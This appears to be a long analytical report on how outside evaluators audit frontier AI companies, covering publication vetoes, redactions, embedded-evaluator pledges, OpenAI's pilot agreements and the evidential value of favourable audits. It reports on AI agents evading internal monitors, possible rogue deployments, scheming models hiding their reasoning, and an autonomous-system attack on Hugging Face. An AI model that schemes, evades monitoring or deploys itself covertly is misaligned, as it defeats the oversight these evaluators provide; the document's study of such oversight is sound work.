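| Bar on publishing | Stop the report | Everything, perhaps even that an evaluation took place |

When an evaluator must keep the material a company provides confidential, normally only the evidence is hidden from the public. Companies need this protection, since few would share internal logs if the evaluator could post them online. Letting the company check a draft for accuracy can improve the report, because its staff may spot mistakes and the evaluator still decides what to change.

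The redaction clause in the pymetrics contract covered only proprietary information. Under a clause like that, an evaluator could still write that monitoring was too weak, whereas a company free to redact anything could remove that conclusion.

A company with the right to approve the whole text or to bar publication can always suppress an unfavourable conclusion. The right to approve can mislead readers more than the right to bar publication, because the company can use it to bargain for softer wording in a report that still carries the evaluator's name.

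If a contract defines the evaluator's own findings as confidential information, the confidentiality clause alone is enough to prevent the evaluator from publishing them.

### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. OpenAI says it reviews and approves the testers' publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy.

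The excerpts give OpenAI more power than that. One lets testers use their work in non-commercial research if they disclose no confidential information and OpenAI approves the publication in writing. It doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. Confidential information includes anything a tester creates or discovers by using a non-public model, so it covers testers' findings as well as the material OpenAI supplied.

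A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date. Releasing the finished model doesn't make earlier checkpoints or special versions without safeguards public. Evaluators often test these versions, so some of their most informative results may stay confidential after the model is on sale. In another excerpt, confidentiality mostly ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

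The agreement's own terms are also confidential. Taken literally, this means testers need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what OpenAI could remove. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing excerpts from it, which it calls illustrative, because readers can now ask whether a particular tester worked under those terms.

### METR's reports on OpenAI models

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote on the forum LessWrong that the material METR removed included details and exact wording from the "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on METR's interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

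The checklist matters most because METR had to take OpenAI's answers on trust and readers couldn't see how carefully OpenAI had worded them.

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR listed its main assumptions beside a summary of what OpenAI had told it about each. METR stated that it had not verified OpenAI's answers.

METR extrapolated from past progress to put a ceiling on what OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months. It estimated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally for 60 days before release. METR settled on a ceiling of 20 hours, which it considered too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. OpenAI then supplied information that made METR more confident in the ceiling, but the published summary includes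 only the fact that this information was confidential, so readers can't tell how much difference it made.

METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and that it had not changed any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR (2026) repeated the warning for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI still had that right.

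METR accepted these terms so that companies could share technical details without fear of a leak, and so that it could try out evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. These are good reasons for a confidentiality check, but they don't explain why OpenAI needed the power to block a conclusion. The informal understanding would be weak protection if METR found something seriously damaging. METR's assurance that it changed no conclusions is useful evidence about the reports it published, but not about any report that a company blocked.

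### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments. The first assessment covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called METR's review a pilot of a potential accountability process. METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by November 2026, and the first three show what a reviewer can tell readers about missing text.

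For the first review, in October 2025, METR saw the report both with and without redactions, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's substantive disagreements with Anthropic.

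The redactions covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data, and Anthropic marked where each one occurred. METR found the redactions justified on balance and said the only ones material to its assessment concerned the increase in effective computing power used for Claude Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added a description of what it had withheld.

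METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist, but it could report that one of them had needed correcting. Anthropic had first indicated that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

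The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made five redactions, four for intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought they were mostly appropriate, but noted that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have released part of one redacted passage with little downside. These are minor complaints, but they show that a reviewer can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

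METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private correspondence, which included answers to more than two dozen questions. In one case, METR objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, but dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. METR labelled the issue as resolved by private correspondence, without telling readers what the explanation was.

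Reviewing a draft can also hide how much a company had to fix. METR's first draft review in 2025 listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, mostly without showing what had changed. In 2026, Anthropic again revised its report in response to METR's comments, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review, but this time it published both versions. METR (2026) recommended the earlier version because it assessed the report as METR had first received it.

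Anthropic had the right to veto the 2026 reviews altogether. But METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything. It could also say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if a review never appeared. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about changes in training. METR wants future agreements to let the company make redactions but not give it a general veto.

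In May 2026, METR published a more critical review despite the veto. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero.

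Anthropic followed up with five employees who had initially chosen other answers. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR judged the evidence inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic made no redactions to the review.

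This is good evidence that a company with a veto may still let serious criticism through. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have let METR publish a finding that the model was dangerous.

### Four companies and one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further in limiting companies' control over publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR didn't need anyone's approval for the public report, though it sent the companies a draft a week before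 the planned publication and made minor edits in response.

METR could therefore publish the uncomfortable finding that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such deployments highly robust.

However, the terms allowed any company to leave silently before it approved the release of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest safeguards had left after reading their private reports, the public would have read about the other four without knowing that two had left. There is no sign that this happened.

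The companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted these changes only where it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also admitted to holding back. It depends on good relationships with the companies, so it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An evaluator might reasonably drop weak claims anyway, but METR's account shows that a company can influence a text without any right to approve it, because the evaluator hopes to be invited back.

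### What evaluators disclose about their own work

Evaluation reports on frontier AI systems tend to disclose little about the evaluators' access or the integrity of the process. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 such reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of several topics. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes who selected and paid the evaluators.

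Only three of the 20 reports gave any details on integrity, mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison rather than about the evaluators. METR's three reports all scored zero on integrity. The scores are coarse and measure only disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean an evaluation was bad.

Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators complete an "audit card", either as a separate document or as part of the report. It covers six topics:

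- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested and why
- how they tested it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how they were selected and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

Evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card should explain when the results will become obsolete, for instance after substantial further training. None of the 20 reports explained this.

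METR's log of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation shows why such details are useful. METR received the first checkpoint on 4 November 2025. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. These dates show readers that METR had about two days to repeat its tests before sharing the report, which they could not tell from the results alone.

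The Canadian AI Safety Institute has given similar advice as part of the AAIMES Network, an international network of government evaluators. The network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and methods, the model's version and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. For example, an evaluator that broke a model's safeguards could tell the public that it had succeeded and give the developer the exact prompts so that the developer could fix the problem.

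Both proposals would help readers, but neither fully deals with the company's control over publication. The Canadian advice asks evaluators to explain their relationship with the developer, but not specifically whether the developer could veto the report. It also treats withholding as the evaluator's decision, although the contract may give that decision to the company. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive parts of an audit card, which could let a company remove the entry that describes its influence.

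### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Some details should stay private. Publishing the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would show criminals how to do it. Publishing test questions can spoil a test, because developers may train later models on them. Trade secrets also deserve some protection, and evaluators can't expect access to them if they won't keep them confidential. METR has six levels of confidentiality for this reason. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name.

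These reasons justify withholding details much more often than conclusions. In the monitoring example, a description of the 30 successful attacks would help an attacker a lot. The number alone would help much less, and the conclusion that the software is too weak would add little more. If even the conclusion were dangerous, the evaluator could delay publishing it for a fixed period while the company repaired the software.

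All redactions look alike, so without further information readers can only guess which ones matter. One missing sentence might name a training technique, while another might reveal that nobody monitors half of the company's agents. A company could label both as commercially sensitive with some justification.

### Meta-transparency

Meta-transparency would give readers some of that information. It is an evaluator's right to publish the conditions and limits of its work, including what the company refused to provide. In the monitoring example, the evaluator could write that the company had removed two passages, identify which one contained important evidence for its conclusion, and report that the company had refused to share the previous month's logs. Readers still wouldn't know what the passages contained.

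METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports came close to this in practice. For full protection, the contract would have to bar the company from removing such statements. A company could then block a damaging report only if the public were told it had done so, which would make blocking less attractive. The OpenAI excerpts don't guarantee this, because they make the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI let METR disclose OpenAI's approval rights, but a tester with less standing might have more trouble getting that permission.

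Readers would still have to trust the evaluator to judge what is material, even though the evaluator may want to work with the company again. A government body could check that judgement by reading the unredacted text, much as the Canadian advice suggests sharing sensitive results with trusted institutions. Meta-transparency also can't reveal records that the evaluator never knew to request, and it would expose a silent exit only if the evaluator had the right to name companies that left.

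## What changed when AI companies let evaluators work inside?

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which lets an embedded evaluator see roughly what a staff researcher sees. By early December, METR had a team in Anthropic's offices and had published two reports on the company. OpenAI had signed more restrictive agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, was publicly disputing how OpenAI interpreted their agreement.

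### Why evaluators wanted to see the training

In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argued that testing the final version of a model may not be enough to detect scheming. A scheming model can pass such tests if it does nothing alarming when its developers could catch it and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to work out how it would act in other situations. The evidence may then survive only in earlier checkpoints, saved before the model learned to hide its tendency to scheme. Apollo thought scheming was likely to be easier to spot during training, but was very uncertain.

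Apollo proposed three kinds of inspection. Outsiders could test earlier checkpoints without knowing how the company had trained them. They could also inspect the training material, including the examples the model imitated, the tasks it practised on and the rewards it received. This could show whether training had rewarded deception, which checkpoint tests can't establish. The company could also give outsiders a record of what went wrong during training and how its staff responded.

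Such a record can reveal a problem that the data alone would not. Suppose staff notice a model writing about how to fool its graders and add training examples with more wholesome reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it 30 times may teach the model to write reassuring reasoning without changing its aims. Each batch would look harmless to an inspector who didn't know why staff had added it.

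These inspections can run during training, so they needn't delay a release, whereas testing the final version might. Apollo argued that a company has good commercial reasons to look for faults that make a model less useful, but few to inspect it for misbehaviour that is hard to notice in the finished product.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, gave further reasons to work inside a company. Some of the worst risks arise while the company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, as on the model. Apollo's main example was an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argued that the problem arose too early in development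 for testing of a final checkpoint to have caught it.

### The September pledges

Anthropic made the first pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wanted every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

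Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with a similar promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the Hugging Face attack had by then shaken the AI field.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). By that description, the Accord commits companies to much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A company could partner with an evaluator for six weeks on one narrow question and plausibly claim to have complied.

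Gyges didn't think even the stronger promise would provide a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and too many ties to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

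Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and a bank can't remove its supervisors the way Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. It is harder to tell how much the social ties matter. METR disagreed with Anthropic in public both before and after the pledge, which is some evidence against the idea that those ties decide its conclusions.

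OpenAI published its own plans for outside assessment later that month. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw, but less sense for a finding that the company overstated a model's safety, because readers can use that finding immediately.

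### Apollo's principles

On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they could achieve little if evaluators lacked the necessary access, if they had too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions about its models. Apollo described its principles as a minimal starting point and based many of them on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries.

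The principles give evaluators the job of verifying or falsifying specific safety claims by the developer. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently in order to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors:

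- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally
- the company would detect the reasoning behind it.

This design makes an evaluation easier to judge than an open-ended review. For each claim, readers can ask what evidence would disprove it and whether the evaluator could have seen that evidence. Checking the third claim, for example, requires records of how the company used the model, because an evaluator could run thousands of tests without learning whether the model had tried to disable a monitor the previous month.

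### METR moves into Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and could use internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

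Anthropic said it aimed for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It wanted evaluators who were experts in testing frontier models and knew how such tests go wrong. They also had to be independent, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

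METR's publication rights also improved. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its risk reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted text and whether any finding depended significantly on it. These terms are close to what METR had said it wanted from future agreements.

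Two reports published on 5 November showed how these terms worked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR therefore included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

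Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is an unusually good reason here, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one company could serve as instructions for another. But the redactions were also a greater loss to readers than usual, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts might have reached a different view if they had seen the evidence, but without it they can only decide how far to trust METR's view.

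METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other non-public data when it wrote the companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but disagreed about the early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

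This disagreement mattered because an early warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high. But as in METR's critical review in May, the two sides agreed that the risk itself was low.

Even with its redactions, METR's assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and it led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR.

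### A monitoring test and three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had let outsiders examine its internal safeguards before it signed the November agreements. METR described the exercise on 22 October in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks with deep access to the 21 July version of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring.

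By 9 October, OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. NPR reported that all three later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November agreements, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

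NPR's November article doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. Korbak worked with evaluators, but that alone doesn't show that this work was the cause. A grievance may bias a former employee's judgement of the company, but Korbak also knew at first hand how OpenAI dealt with outside investigators. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could make the embedded evaluators' work harder if other employees become more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

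### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Assessors would get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

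That principle differs from employee-like access. An employee who hears of a strange result can usually look it up, ask a colleague and pursue it with another team. An assessor given a list of resources has to ask for anything that isn't on it, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The list may work very well for a precise question, but it is less useful for finding a problem that nobody anticipated when they drew it up.

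Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a six-person Apollo team to spend four months examining OpenAI's models for subversion. The four areas of study closely follow the four claims in Apollo's October proposal. Apollo plans two public reports, one on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning.

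METR's first assignment was to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. METR would use samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. It could set its own priorities, but only within the selected run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR had also preliminarily agreed on another test of the monitoring system.

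Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description. Such work may well make models safer, but its main purpose differs from that of an audit, which is meant to inform outsiders.

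Transluce, a non-profit research lab, would examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement, describes the pilot's terms in the most detail. The table compares these terms with Apollo's and with those of METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

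| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments, including of AI that speeds up AI research | Whether models subvert their developers' control | Scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Time | Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Described as employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents |
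| What the company may keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about this | Whether there were redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

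Like METR, Transluce accepts no payment for its work, and OpenAI covers only the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when visitors will see valuable secrets. In its July proposal, Apollo Research distinguished between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and information that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as details of an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by limiting how much leaves its machines, but once a visitor has seen an algorithm, it has to rely on confidentiality agreements and on having chosen trustworthy people.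 But a company could also use its power of approval to exclude a capable critic.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first approaches its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce can therefore appeal above the staff it works with every day, but not to a fully external body, because the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

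The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction on Transluce, which will have access to at least one such model. Suppose this model deceives its users in 12 of 100 tests and a released model does so in two. The committee would see both results, because Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted findings, but the public report could include only the result for the released model. Readers would learn nothing about the model that OpenAI's staff may be relying on, even though risks from internal use were a main reason for embedding evaluators.

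Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions. This partly addresses the problem, because readers will at least know about the refusals. Transluce also told readers before it started that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, which makes it harder to overstate the pilot.

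### Talking to employees

Staff can tell evaluators things that no document contains, but Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of the monitors was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement, called an attestation, or look for the gap in the monitoring records if it has access to them. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't access the records, Apollo can't publish the engineer's claim, but it can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

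The rule is defensible because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a rumour in an official-looking report could do unfair damage. Apollo would want to check an engineer's claim anyway. But the rule gives OpenAI control over one of the two ways to check it, and OpenAI also controls much of the evidence needed for the other.

OpenAI also limits Apollo's contact with employees by approving a list of staff whom the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. An employee would therefore be unable to raise a concern with them discreetly.

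Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally.

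OpenAI's reply makes sense as a defence of a pilot, but it doesn't reconcile the pilot with Altman's promise, because employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible and still welcomed the agreements, because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily and chosen credible partners.

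### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in a public post that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. On 5 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that the talks were continuing.

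The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because Meinke was describing the full scope of the assessment and Chen was describing the initial access. OpenAI might have meant to start with a small part of one training run and add more later, while Apollo understood that part to be all it would get. OpenAI's announcement was vague enough to allow such a misunderstanding. For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, but didn't say how many models and checkpoints it would share or who would decide which data was relevant.

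In July, Apollo had itself suggested starting small, with a pilot that might compare two neighbouring checkpoints that behaved very differently. The developer would share only the training data from between them. The aim was for evaluators and developers to work out their methods together at little risk to the developer. Under the November agreement, Apollo was to assess four specific claims, which need much more evidence.

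Inspecting one stage of training could disprove the claim that training did not encourage subversion, but it couldn't come close to confirming it. If a training run had 40 stages and one of them rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo would have a 1 in 40 chance of seeing the problem by inspecting a single stage chosen at random. If OpenAI chose the stage, readers couldn't calculate the chance. Training data would provide even less support for the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use, because the data don't record what a model did after training.

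Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo that Faisal quotes. It judged the access on offer "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", and less than OpenAI had promised in an announcement that already fell short of Altman's pledge. If Meinke described the access accurately, the finding that it was insufficient is hard to dispute. But Nightingale had criticised the programme from the start, and the memo can't establish what OpenAI intended to provide.

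Apollo had earlier said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its announcement had therefore described a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. The dispute suggests why Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Under the confidentiality terms OpenAI had published for earlier testers, Meinke might have needed the company's permission to complain. With the dispute public, OpenAI would find it hard to cite a reassuring report from Apollo without also explaining how much Apollo had been able to see.

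Of the three dangers that Apollo named in September, the pilot best addresses a lack of resources, with six people, four months and OpenAI's promise of the necessary tools and computing power. Access is the subject of the dispute. It is harder to predict how much influence the findings will have. Transluce's complete findings will go to a board committee that oversees OpenAI, which is more than METR could count on when it tested GPT-4, but the terms Transluce published don't require OpenAI to change anything in response.

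## How much does a favourable report prove when the auditee set its terms?

Apollo complained that it could see too little of OpenAI's training to assess the claims it had agreed to assess. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much such limits matter to someone reading a favourable report.

Suppose that half of 2,000 AI systems have a serious fault, and that a full audit passes 20% of the faulty systems and 95% of the sound ones. Then 200 faulty systems and 950 sound ones pass. A reader who knows only that a system passed should put the chance of a fault at 200 in 1,150, or about 17%. The chance was 50% before the audit, so a pass is strong evidence that a system is sound.

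### What a pass is worth

Suppose the audit covers only half of the places where the fault could lie, such as half of a vendor's products or half the stages of a model's training. If that half is chosen at random, 500 of the faulty systems have their fault inside the audit's scope, and 100 of these pass. The other 500 have their fault outside it, so they pass as often as sound systems do, and 475 of them pass. Of the 1,525 systems that pass in total, 575, or 38%, are faulty.

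If the auditee knows where the fault is and leaves that half out of the audit, faulty systems pass as often as sound ones. The chance of a fault stays at 50% after a pass, so the reader learns nothing from the report, even though the auditor worked honestly and competently. If the auditee has only a hunch and leaves out the fault three times in four, the chance of a fault after a pass is about 45%.

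An auditee can also commission several full audits and choose which result to publish. Suppose it can try three independent audits and publish one pass. A faulty system has a 51% chance of failing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so 488 of the 1,000 faulty systems get at least one pass, as do nearly all the sound ones. A system with a published pass therefore has a 33% chance of being faulty, which would rise to 47% with ten attempts.

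| Terms of the audit | Faulty systems with a pass (of 1,000) | Sound systems with a pass (of 1,000) | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 200 | 950 | 17% |
| Random half of the possible places | 575 | 950 | 38% |
| Auditee leaves out the half with the fault | 950 | 950 | 50% |
| Three full audits, one pass published | 488 | 1,000 | 33% |

The figure for three audits holds only if the audits are independent. Auditors who use the same methods tend to miss the same faults, so extra attempts help the auditee less. If all three auditors always agreed, the chance would fall back to 17%.

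Several audits would help readers a great deal if the auditee published every result. The chance of a fault would be only 1% after three passes, but 98% after one pass and two fails. If the auditee publishes only a single pass, readers can't tell which of these happened.

The same formula gives every figure in the table:

P(fault | pass) = *πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*),

where *π* is the share of systems with a fault before the audit, *a* is the share of faulty systems that get a pass, and *b* is the share of sound systems that do. An auditee that narrows the scope or hides failed attempts mainly raises *a*. Once *a* equals *b*, a pass leaves the reader's estimate where it was, whatever the starting point.

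Readers usually can't tell which row of the table applies. HireVue, for example, chose the one use case that ORCAA examined. What the result implied about HireVue's other products depended on what the company already knew about them, and the report's readers had no way to find that out.

### What silence is worth

Many companies publish nothing. If all 2,000 systems go through a full audit and companies publish only passes, the systems without a published result are the 850 that failed, of which 800 are faulty and 50 are sound. A system with no published result then has a 94% chance of being faulty.

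Economists have argued that companies in this position should end up disclosing nearly everything. The argument goes back to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose auditors award grades from 1 to 5, the same number of companies get each grade, and customers know that every company has been graded. If nobody publishes, customers assume an average grade of 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies then drops to 2, so those with a 3 publish as well. The average drops to 1.5, the companies with a 2 publish, and customers can correctly assume that any company still silent has a 1. Economists call this unraveling.

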